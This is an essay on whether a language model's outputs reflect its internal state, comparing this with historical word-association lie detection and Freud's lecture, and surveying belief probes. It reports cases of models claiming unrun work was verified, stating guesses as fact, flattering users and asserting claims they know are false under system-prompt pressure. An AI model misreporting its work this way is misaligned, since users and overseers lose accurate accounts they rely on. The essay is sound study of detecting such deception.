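# Do a Language Model's Words Reveal Its Internal State? A Comparison with Lie Detection and Psychoanalysis

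## How a language model's words come out of its internal state

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to reply like a helpful assistant. To make its predictions, a model computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Most users see only the words it produces. How much those words reveal about the internal state matters because users accept a model's account of its own work without checking it, and developers read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

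Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant whether it looked at a configuration file before changing it, and the assistant answers, "Yes, I checked the file." From a human colleague, that answer would be fairly good evidence that he opened the file and remembers doing so. But he might be lying, which is what lie detection addresses, or he might be sincere but wrong about himself, which is what psychoanalysis claims to address. Whether either comparison suits a language model depends on how the model produces its answer.

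### From text to numbers and back

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens roughly match words. Text in other languages takes more tokens per word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title with 12 words that becomes 27 tokens. Every token has an index number in a fixed vocabulary.

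The software joins the programmer's question to the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. It splits the combined text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Each list has 768 or 1,024 numbers in the textbook's example and several thousand in bigger models. Training has set these numbers so that tokens with similar meanings get similar lists.

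The lists then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in small older models and 80 or more in large ones. The model keeps one running list at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. At the first layer, this list encodes little more than the token at that position, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns the list into a prediction of the next token. Each layer has an "attention" step, which can move information from one token's list into another's, and a "feedforward" step, which works on one token at a time, according to 2025 lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. Attention can therefore bring information about a file name to the position where the answer begins, two thousand tokens later.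 The numbers the model computes at all layers and positions are called its activations.

A model's middle layers can hold something different from both the input and the output. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, a 2026 interview, the computer scientist David Bau describes a model translating the Spanish word *gato* (cat) into Portuguese, where the word is also *gato*. The model could get this right by copying the word. But when researchers apply the model's output step to the middle layers, they get "cat" and "feline" in English, and sometimes the Chinese word for cat. The model represents something like the concept of a cat between reading *gato* and writing it, which a reader couldn't guess from the output.

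At the end of the stack, the model has one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example for the phrase "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax is applied, and lower values make the highest-scoring token more likely. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. The software adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, until the model produces a token that ends the reply.

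So chance also affects which word the state produces. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.3, the same state will produce "yes" in about six runs out of ten and "no" in about three. The programmer sees only one of these runs. After the model writes "yes", it computes everything that follows with that "yes" as part of the input, so it is likely to continue with a confident "I checked the file" however close the two probabilities were.

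### How little fits into one word

A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits of information, so one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. By comparison, a medium-sized model might have 4,096 activations at each position in each layer, with each activation stored in 16 bits. That makes 65,536 bits per layer, or about two million bits over 32 layers.

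Both figures are upper limits. Real tokens carry much less than 17 bits because the options are far from equally likely. The choice among "all", "the", "your" and "that", for example, carries about 1.75 bits. The activations also hold less information than their storage size suggests. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats verbal reasoning as lossy compression of an underlying process. It counts only the reliable bits in each number and warns that internal states may also encode noise and spurious correlations. Even if only one bit per number were reliable, a single layer would hold about 250 times as much information as a token can.

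*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on how models reason about chess, concludes that when the model outputs a word, whatever else its state represented is lost, such as several plausible next steps or a real ambiguity between them. This seems right for someone reading the words but a little too strong for the model itself, since attention at later positions can still use the lists of numbers computed at earlier ones. There is, however, a separate argument that long reasoning has to pass through text.

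These numbers show that a model's words must leave out most of its internal state, but they don't show whether the words leave out the part that matters. The programmer wants to know whether the model opened the file, which takes one bit to answer. A single word can carry that much, and the upper limit for a reply of 1,300 tokens is more than 20,000 bits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some evidence that the selection of what a model can report is orderly. The models in that study had a small set of internal representations that they could report and reason with, amid a much larger volume of processing that they could not report.

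### Different states, same answer

An assistant that works with files also acts by producing tokens. Some of its output is a command to another program. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads. If the assistant did open the file, its input contains the command and the file's contents. Its "yes" can then come from activations that carry that record, which is the closest equivalent to a colleague's memory of opening the file.

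The same "yes" can come from a guess. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic drew on 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, and Claude classified the problems. In 41 of the uses the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of those 16, which is close to the programmer's case, the model rebuilt a revenue report, ran a series of static checks, and told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end", though it had never run the report. The user ran it immediately, and it failed.

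The sentence alone can't show whether the model lied. In human writing about software, a list of passed checks often leads up to the word "verified", and a model could produce the word without any internal representation of a skipped step. OpenAI reports a similar-looking example from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, but the script had only assigned the known target value. The company's monitoring system concluded that the model knew the claim was false. The monitor evaluates a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so it had more evidence than the sentence in the draft. Its verdict is still an inference from text, and it depends heavily on what "knew" means.

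A tendency to flatter can also shape a model's words. Bau told Persuasion that models seem to tell everyone they have asked a brilliant question, because they learned in training that compliments work. When a programmer writes "you did check the file, right?", "yes" becomes the more agreeable answer, and that alone can raise its probability.

A model's words may also come from role-play, in which they belong to a character (a persona) that the model has been set to produce, or follow from an instruction to make a certain claim. Anthropic found its later model Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often went along with system prompts asking it to assert claims it "knows to be false". Even when the words don't show that a model is playing a role, its activations may. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*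 reports that when a Claude model played a character other than Claude, the concept "fictional" was active inside it while it wrote the character's lines.

### What training rewards

Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token over billions or trillions of tokens of mostly human text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82. If the model had given it 0.08, the penalty would have been 2.53. The probabilities given to all other tokens drop out of the formula, as Jurafsky and Martin show. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the penalty. Human text contains both honest and dishonest claims to have checked a file, and the model gets the lowest penalty by predicting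 whichever claim a writer would make in that context.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. The first, instruction tuning, trains the model to predict the replies in a large collection of example tasks. The second, preference alignment, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. A person or another model has marked one reply in each pair as better, and training makes that reply more probable. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model when its output passes an automatic check, such as whether its answer to a mathematics problem is right.

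In the last two stages, a reply wins by how it looks to a judge, and the textbook's examples show that a false reply can win. One prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The losing reply is "Yes". The winning reply opens with "I don't really know" and then claims that in the US all processed foods sold in bottles are called smoothies. Another prompt asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires the answer to include one of three fixed phrases. The check tests only whether one of the phrases is present, so "My answer is yes" passes as well as "My answer is no".

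A judge who sees only the reply has to reward an honest "yes, I checked the file" and a dishonest one equally, because the text is identical. If the judge also has the record of the model's commands, they can tell which is true, and training can push the model towards true statements about what it did. But this training rewards agreement with the record. Neither it nor prediction rewards accurate reports of the internal state as such. To add that reward, a developer would first need an independent way of knowing what the state was.

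Training might still produce accurate reports as a by-product. If the activations already contain the fact that the file was opened, using it is probably the easiest way for the model to answer correctly. Post-training also changes more than wording. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it causes assistant-like reactions such as empathy or concern about safety to appear in the activations while the model is still reading the user's message. Only experiments can show whether such by-products make a model's reports reliable.

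### Looking past the answer

Researchers have four main sources of evidence beyond the answer itself, including chains of thought and self-reports. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model samples it token by token, like the rest of its output, and Bau calls it "another output of the neural network", worth reading but not a full account. A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, reasons or dispositions, usually in reply to a question about them.

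The other two methods, probing and steering, work on the model's internal numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. It has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute the property itself, in which case its success would show little about the model. In steering, researchers add a vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept, to the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

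Bau's example in Persuasion shows why a probe may not be enough. A woman asks a model whether it turned down her loan because of her gender, and the model answers that it doesn't know her gender. Developers train models not to show gender bias, so one would expect that answer however the model made the decision. A probe could show that the model's activations encode her gender, which would cast doubt on the denial, but the model might not have used that information. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of her gender, keep the rest of the application the same, and see whether the decision changes.

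### Three questions about one sentence

A model's statement "Yes, I checked the file" raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the statement is true, which we can check in the record of commands without a theory of the model's mind. The second is whether the model "believes" the statement, in the sense that its internal state represents it as true. The third is whether the statement describes how the model got to its answer.

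Most combinations of answers are possible. A model that guesses "yes" and happens to be right has made a true statement without believing it in any useful sense. Another model might open the file, find a setting that looks safe, and write "the setting is safe, I checked the file". That statement is true, and the activations may well represent it as true. But if the programmer had already written that he was pretty sure the setting was safe, the model might have given the same verdict without reading the file, in which case the check had no effect on the verdict. To find out, one would have to rerun the model without the programmer's remark, or with a dangerous setting in the file.

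Corrections need to be read with the same care. In another case from Mythos 5, the model reported a security problem that might let one customer's credentials be used for another's requests, and called the outcome "indeterminate". When a user doubted this, the model checked the test session, found that nothing had ever run there, and wrote that its wording implied an observation when "we never looked". The correction is accurate about the test, since the session held zero events. But it doesn't by itself show why the model wrote the earlier sentence, because it was written afterwards and anyone with the same record could have written it.

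## A secret kept from others and a secret unknown to its owner

In the early 1900s, psychologists timed people's replies to single words to try to learn what they would not or could not say. Criminal investigators hoped that this word-association test would expose lying suspects. Doctors used it on patients who seemed not to know what was troubling them. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, compared the two uses in a lecture to law students in 1906. His comparison is a good starting point for sorting the ways in which a language model's words can fail to match its internal state.

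### A word, a reply and a stopwatch

The experimenter reads out a word, and the subject answers as quickly as possible with the first word that comes to mind, such as "cat" for "dog". The experimenter writes down the reply and the time it took, then continues through a list of perhaps a hundred words. A stopwatch marked in fifths of a second was good enough, according to Peterson and Jung's *Psycho-Physical Investigations with the Galvanometer and Pneumograph in Normal and Insane Individuals* (1907). In *On the Witness Stand* (1908), the Harvard psychologist Hugo Münsterberg describes a more precise instrument, an electric clock that started when the experimenter's lips moved and stopped when the subject's did. If a subject needed 0.325 seconds just to repeat "dog" and 0.975 seconds to answer "cat", then connecting the two ideas had taken 0.65 seconds.

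Psychologists learned little from these measurements until Eugen Bleuler and Carl Gustav Jung, two psychiatrists in Zurich, offered an explanation for the odd and slow replies. They thought these came from a "complex", a group of emotionally charged ideas that the word had triggered. In *The Association Method*, Jung (1910) describes a woman of 30 who had fits of jealousy, although she was sure that she loved her husband and that he gave her no cause. The words that most disturbed her replies were "to pray", "to marry", "happiness", "false", "fear" and "contented". Jung told her that she was unhappy in her marriage and had fantasies of being unfaithful. She denied it at first, then admitted it and added more. Jung took this as confirmation, but a patient may also come to agree because a doctor tells her what she feels, and there was no outside record to check.

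A crime leaves facts that can be checked. In 1904 Max Wertheimer and Julius Klein, students of the criminologist Hans Gross in Prague, proposed trying the word association test on suspects. They argued that a crime leaves its own complex of people, events and feelings in the culprit's mind. Words connected with the crime should then draw either an incriminating reply or a slow one, since the culprit needs time to find something harmless to say. *Experimental Interrogations* (Hofman, 2025) traces the history of their method. Jung accused them of plagiarism, but later withdrew the charge and conceded that they had seen this use first.

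Münsterberg imagines a man who has killed a woman in a room with a caged canary. The examiner says "bird". The man thinks of the canary, catches himself and says "sparrow". A moment later the examiner says "colour", and the man promptly answers "yellow".

### Freud's lecture to the law students

Freud's audience had already begun to try the test in mock trials. In the lecture, printed in English in his *Collected Papers* (1924), Freud compared the forensic version to an equation in which the known and the unknown have changed places. A doctor reads out arbitrary words to find a complex he doesn't know, whereas an investigator already knows the complex, because he knows the crime, and picks words from it to find out whether the suspect has it too.

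Freud listed four signs that a word has touched a complex: an odd reply, a slow reply, a changed reply when the examiner repeats the list, and after-effects on the words that follow. All four occur in a case of Jung's that Münsterberg retells. A man suspected his 18-year-old nephew of stealing money, and Jung tested the nephew on the pretext of examining his nerves, with 37 words about the theft scattered through a list of a hundred. The nephew took 1.6 seconds on average to answer neutral words, but 4.6 seconds to answer "thief" and 9.6 to answer "police". He answered "water" to "bread", and bread and water were the supposed diet of a prison. He answered "theft" to "crime" the first time and "murder" the second. The first of these answers took only 1.8 seconds, but he then found no reply to "cook" in 20 seconds. He vehemently denied stealing, but confessed when Jung told him, from the replies,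 that he had bought a watch with the money and given his sister presents.

Freud told the students that psychoanalysts had used much the same signs for over a decade. He asked patients to say whatever came into their heads, and he took a pause to mean that the thought they were holding back belonged to the complex, even if they didn't know why they had paused. He also listened for odd turns of phrase. When he didn't know where to begin with a dream, he had the patient tell it again and looked at the parts where the wording changed. Only the after-effects had no separate counterpart, because an analyst doesn't interrupt with a new, neutral word.

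Both the criminal and the hysteric produce these signs, but the criminal knows his secret and hides it from the court, while the hysteric does not know his own. Doctors of the time diagnosed hysteria when they could find no physical cause for symptoms such as paralysis or loss of speech. Münsterberg mentions a woman who fell mute every evening after sunset. Years before, she had forced herself to stay silent at that hour by her sick father's bedside, and her voice came back once she remembered the scene. Freud explained such cases by repression, in which the patient pushes certain ideas out of conscious thought and those ideas then cause the symptoms. He called the patient's ignorance genuine, "though not altogether complete", but said the criminal only pretends not to know.

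Freud concluded from this that a patient helps the analyst because he hopes for a cure, while an accused man has every reason not to help the court. The analyst must also bring the patient to see the truth, whereas a court needs only to convince itself. The resistance that produces the signs arises at the boundary between the unconscious and the conscious in the patient, but is entirely conscious in the criminal. Freud warned that nobody yet knew whether the two kinds of resistance look the same from outside. The law forbade catching the accused off guard, so he would be concentrating on not giving himself away, which might also change his reactions.

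Münsterberg believed that deliberate concealment would still slow a person's replies, because watching one's words takes time. He gave a word-association test to an imprisoned man who had confessed to several murders and named another man as his accomplice. The murderer answered "confession" with "truth" in 0.8 seconds, as fast as he answered "tobacco" with "pipe". Münsterberg concluded that he was hiding nothing and believed his own story. Yet the jury had acquitted the alleged accomplice. Münsterberg wrote that a speaker's sincerity is far from proof that what he says is true, and a fast, untroubled reply is evidence only of sincerity.

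### The innocent who reacts as guilty

A child accused of something he hasn't done may deny it truthfully and still cry as if he were guilty, because he has done something similar that nobody knows about. Freud thought that many neurotic adults react the same way, because they already feel guilty and connect that feeling to the new accusation. He doubted that the test could distinguish them from people who had done what they were accused of.

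Jung knew the objection that words like "theft" and "police" might upset innocent people too. He replied that only experience could show whether an upset innocent person reacts like a guilty one, and he offered a case from 1908. Someone had stolen 70 francs from a nurse's cupboard, and he tested three other nurses. The head nurse made the worst impression on him. Her pulse was 120 after the test, he found her expression suspicious, and she knew every detail of the theft because the victim had told her. But the critical words slowed her replies by only 2 units on Jung's scale (probably fifths of a second), and those of the nurse who cleaned the room by 3. The third nurse, a friend of the head nurse, slowed by 6 units and confessed that evening.

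The measurements were more accurate here than Jung's own observation, and they distinguished a guilty woman from an innocent one who had the same knowledge. But this was one case with three suspects, and a random choice would have identified the guilty one a third of the time.

Jung's best-known criminal case went worse. As Hofman recounts, Hans Näf, a dental technician in Zurich, was accused of murdering his wife, who had died of gas poisoning in 1934. Jung read him 407 words in a session of over three hours. Two thirds of the critical words led to disturbances, and none of the neutral ones did. Jung testified that Näf was guilty, and the court convicted him. At a retrial in 1938, the psychologist Hans Kunz argued that fear and the long investigation could have produced the same reactions, and Näf was acquitted. Jung had ruled out fear because, in his experience, innocent people react more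 to general accusations and guilty ones to specific details. It seems that the test itself couldn't distinguish guilt from the fear of a man who knew exactly what he was charged with, and that Jung relied on his own judgement to decide between them. The acquittal doesn't show that he was wrong about Näf.

Hofman found no other European trial in which a court heard such a result as evidence of guilt. Most psychologists and lawyers had given up on the method by the First World War. Those who still wanted an objective test turned to recording bodily responses, which led to the polygraph.

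### What a mock trial can prove

Freud told his audience that they could draw no practical conclusions about criminal cases from classroom experiments, because a student who plays the accused is really helping the examiner, however determined he is not to betray himself. He proposed testing the accused in all real cases for some years, keeping the results from the judge, and comparing them with what emerged in each case. According to Hofman, even the larger laboratory studies that psychologists called for never took place. Practising lawyers made a complaint similar to Freud's, that the experimental subjects were mostly young, educated men who had nothing at stake and didn't want to fail their professors.

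The objection also applies to much modern research. Many laboratories now use the Concealed Information Test, in which a suspect denies recognising several items and the examiner looks for a slower denial of the one that only the culprit would know. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 114 studies of timed computer tasks in which lying slowed people by about one standard deviation, a large effect. But experimenters had told nearly all of those people to lie. The slowing is much smaller in studies of how people speak, where a meta-analysis cited in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* found a delay before lies of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

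To test whether being told to cheat matters, Geven and colleagues gave students a quiz with a reward for a perfect score and two questions that almost nobody could answer without looking them up. They told some students to cheat and gave others only the opportunity. In the test that followed, the 107 students who had cheated on instruction and the 142 who had cheated on their own initiative reacted more slowly to the answers they had looked up. This answers part of Freud's objection, but the researchers still told everyone to conceal their knowledge during the test, and students who failed it did not face prison.

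Researchers also run a kind of mock trial on language models. To test a detection method, they may build a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a known fault, such as hiding a certain fact. If the method finds the fault, this shows that it can find faults created this way, but a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training may look different inside the model.

### Four cases for a language model

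Freud contrasted a speaker who hides what he knows with one who doesn't know. For a language model, we need to add the case where the speaker knows and says so, and the case where the question has no settled answer. The examples in the table are invented.

| Case | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie: the model represents the fact and says otherwise | An assistant has skipped a file, its activations encode this, and it writes "I checked the file" | Researchers can read the skipped step from the activations, and the model admits it once it has nothing to gain from the false answer |
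| Confabulation: the model lacks access to the fact about itself and invents an account | A model picks a job applicant because she is first on the list, and explains that she has the most relevant experience | Reordering the list changes the choice, the model gives the same sort of reason for the new one, and removing any motive to mislead makes no difference |
| Introspection: the model has access to the fact and reports it | A model says it wavered between two translations of a word, and its activations did represent both | When researchers suppress one of the two translations inside the model, the report changes to match |
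| No settled fact | Asked which of two made-up names it prefers, a model gives different answers on different runs | Answers shift with harmless changes of wording, and nothing in the activations favours either name beforehand |

Finding a fact in a model's activations does not show that the model lied when it stated otherwise. On Freud's account, the hysteric's secret is also somewhere in his mind, though he doesn't know it. A model could likewise encode the applicant's place on the list in activations that affect its choice but not its explanation. To show a lie, one would have to show that the fact was available when the model wrote the false sentence, for instance by getting a true answer from the same state with a differently worded question. Even then, one would have to argue that the model meant to deceive.

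Introspection is easy to confuse with a good guess. If the model says that it chose an applicant for her experience, it may be right only because people usually choose for that reason, and a second model that read the same application could give the same reason. The evidence in the table therefore involves changing the internal state, not just comparing the report with it.

A model's answers may vary even when its internal state clearly favours "yes", because the software draws tokens at random and will sometimes produce "no". A model may also give the same answer every time because it learned a stock reply in training, even though it has no corresponding internal state to report.

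The assistant could have been lying or confabulating when it called a revenue report "verified end-to-end" without having run it. It was lying only if its activations represented the fact that it hadn't run the report, and if it could have said so.

### Where the comparison breaks

A language model has no pulse to measure, and its response time reveals little about its internal state. Every token passes through the same layers, so an awkward word takes about as long to produce as an easy one. If a reply takes longer, it is usually because the model wrote more text first or the computers were busy. The closest thing to hesitation is when two different answers have nearly equal probabilities, but this also happens with two equally good wordings of the same answer.

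A model also lacks a biography in the sense that Wertheimer and Klein needed. They assumed that a deed leaves a lasting trace in the person who did it, but a conversation doesn't change a model's stored settings unless a developer later trains the model on it. An assistant that skipped a file yesterday, and starts today without yesterday's text, has no memory of skipping it to reveal. It does bring tendencies from training to each conversation, but these aren't memories of a life that it could recover the way the woman recovered the evening at her father's bedside.

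Researchers can also copy a model and question it repeatedly from the same state. When Jung repeated his word list, the subject remembered the first round and might deliberately change a reply. A model can start each run with no memory of the others. Some variation in its replies then comes from the random sampling of tokens, so a changed reply means less than it did for Freud, but researchers can measure how often each reply occurs.

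Copying also helps with the problem of innocent subjects who react as if they were guilty. Researchers can accuse two copies of a model after conversations that are identical except that one copy's record shows it opened the file and the other's shows it didn't. If both apologise, we can't infer from the apology whether a model opened the file. Kunz and Jung couldn't copy Näf, so they could only argue about how he would have reacted if he were innocent.

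Researchers can examine a model's activations directly, whereas Freud and Jung had to infer a complex from what people said and how they said it. Researchers still have to interpret what they find, though. Hofman reports that the psychiatrist Karl Heilbronner objected to the association test because an examiner could read almost any reply as the sign of a complex, and researchers can overinterpret a pattern of activations in the same way. They can test an interpretation by changing the pattern and rerunning the model, a check that Heilbronner's colleagues didn't have. But a probe for lying has to learn from examples that researchers have labelled as lies, and if they got those examples by telling a model to lie, Freud's objection to mock trials applies to the probe as well.

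## Whether a model has beliefs and intentions for its words to reveal

Calling a model's sentence a lie assumes that the model believed something other than what it wrote. Some philosophers and computer scientists reject that assumption because they think language models have no beliefs. If they are right, an assistant that writes "I checked the file" when it hadn't has made a false statement, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was lying or confabulating.

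### The sceptical argument

The sceptics' case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A speaker lies only if he believes his statement is false and intends to deceive someone with it.
2. A language model only predicts text.
3. Predicting text takes no beliefs or intentions.
4. A model therefore has no beliefs or intentions, and its words can't reveal or hide any.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) reply to two well-known versions of this argument in *Still no lie detector for language models*. A shorter version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, quotes both. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning. A year later the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare model can't believe anything, because it only models which words are likely to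 follow which. He allowed that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but someone who says Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is doesn't mean it literally.

One objection is that deception needs no belief. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) summarises the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that someone can deceive by causing a false belief without believing that it is false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) likewise defines deception in models by observable behaviour that could mislead people, and takes no position on what the model believes. This is enough for protecting users, since the user who relied on "verified end-to-end" was misled whatever the model's state. But it does not address whether the words concealed anything. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps that question open by defining deception as a deliberate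 attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a compromise used in Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from models. A reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The definition uses the instruction as a proxy for intention and the model's usual right answer as a proxy for belief. Researchers can therefore apply it without settling whether models have intentions or beliefs, but it excludes cases where an assistant falsely claims to have checked a file without being told to deceive.

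The claim that a model only predicts text fits pretraining but not post-training. A sceptic can easily revise it to say that a model only produces the tokens that training has rewarded. The argument then depends on the claim that a system can do this without having beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann think this claim confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make one. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce. Telling true from false could similarly help a model predict text, because much of that text depends on how things are. And even if a system could predict text without beliefs, it wouldn't follow that existing models do.

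Experiments with the board game Othello provide some evidence that learning to predict can produce an internal picture of the world. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a model that learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The model never had access to a board, but researchers could read the position of the pieces from its activations.

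But a representation isn't necessarily a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world, but points out that beliefs have a special standard of correctness, truth, so a false belief is defective. A model's representation of what a flat-earther would write next can be perfectly good even though the flat-earther is wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim to have shown that models have beliefs. They note that a system sometimes gains little from accuracy, or does better without beliefs at all, and conclude that the question is largely empirical.

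### Two early attempts to read a model's beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested two methods for finding beliefs in the activations of LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had devised one of the methods. Azaria and Mitchell labelled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts as true or false, then trained probes on five of the topics and tested them on the sixth. Their results were fairly impressive, and Levinstein and Herrmann largely reproduced them.

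But almost none of these statements contained a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Five of the six probes they tested did worse than that, as one would expect if they mostly ignored the "not". They then trained probes on all the original statements, including those whose negations were in the test, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still did badly on negated scientific facts. A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), reports that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements were negated.

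The other method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe assigns the two statements numbers *p* and *q* between 0 and 1, and training reduces the penalty (*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)². The first term is zero when the numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second term penalizes assigning 0.5 to every statement. For example, the penalty is 0.25 when both numbers are 0.5, but 0.0001 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

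The formula doesn't depend on which statement is true. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence with a "not" and 0 to every sentence without one has a penalty of zero. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but some of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes learned it anyway. Their probes had very low penalties but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, since the labels of any probe that does worse can be swapped.

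Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more varied training data would help with negation. Friedman and Duede report that later work has overcome many of these failures. One group found two directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

The conceptual problem is harder to solve. To label the training data, researchers need statements that everyone agrees are true or false. Almost all of the true ones will also be widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to textbook authors. A probe that has learned "true and commonly believed" will therefore pass the same tests as one that has learned "true", but the two will differ on the disputed questions where we would most want a probe. Dropping the labels and relying on coherence doesn't help. The probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed"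 and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1, as they do for any other property, so coherence can't single out truth.

### Standards for belief and intention

Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed four standards for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions whose answers we would expect the model to have learned. It should be coherent, so if the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should be uniform, representing truth the same way in statements about cities and statements about numbers. And the model should use it to produce its output. They imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers change the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model now recommends the newspaper,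 it was probably using that representation.

A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. According to Friedman and Duede, there is good evidence for accuracy and some for uniformity, but the evidence for use is disputed, and researchers do not agree on whether models have beliefs.

Friedman and Duede also doubt that these standards can distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. An assistant could similarly treat "the setting is safe" as given because the programmer said so. Whether the assistant believed this or only accepted it, the representation would guide its behaviour and fit with its other representations. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake.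 Telling them apart requires varying the evidence and the stakes and observing what the model does.

Researchers can establish what a model believes before they test a lie detector on it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 model organisms with hidden beliefs, confirmed these beliefs in the models' chains of thought, and showed that they carried over to new tasks. This is better evidence of a belief than a single wrong answer, but the method favours beliefs that a model writes down in its reasoning.

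Researchers have studied intentions less. Friedman and Duede discuss an analysis by the philosopher Williams, who draws his criteria for intention from Michael Bratman's theory of planning. By these criteria, an agent that intends an outcome aims to bring it about. The outcome can be distant or loosely specified, but the agent must commit to a plan that fits with its other plans. Williams applied these criteria to experiments in which a model wrote rhyming couplets. Internal features for a possible final word, such as "hat", affected how the model wrote the line leading to it. But "cat" also continued to affect the line, which Williams took as a sign of weak commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well also keep a backup plan.

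Models seem to have forward-looking states that guide what they write. The content of an intention to deceive would also have to include what someone else will come to believe.

### When the answer and the probe disagree

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model is lying when it writes "true" while a probe reads "false" from its activations. They compared the probabilities that GPT2-XL and GPT-J gave to possible answers with the outputs of probes on the models' last layer. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe's output favoured "no".

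They defined three classes of disagreement. In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure. This use of the word is narrower than the usual one because it refers only to levels of confidence. In "deception", which they put in quotation marks, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe does better on others.

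The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on all three sets of questions. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% against the model's 61.8% on general yes-or-no questions, 88.6% against 84.1% on science exam questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on the factual claims in CREAK. Yet confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for most of the disagreements. On the first two sets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. On the science questions, a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either, at 90.5%, so the probe hadn't simply found a truth that the model was withholding. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

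Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, along with many errors by the probe. GPT-J's own answers to those questions were no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the result. They also note that what they call "deception" is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

These models date from 2019 and 2021, are tiny by today's standards, and were not trained as assistants. The proportions may be very different in current models, which can pursue goals and reason about what a user knows. The classification is still useful because a model's words and activations can disagree for several reasons, most of which don't involve deceit.

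### Whose beliefs they would be

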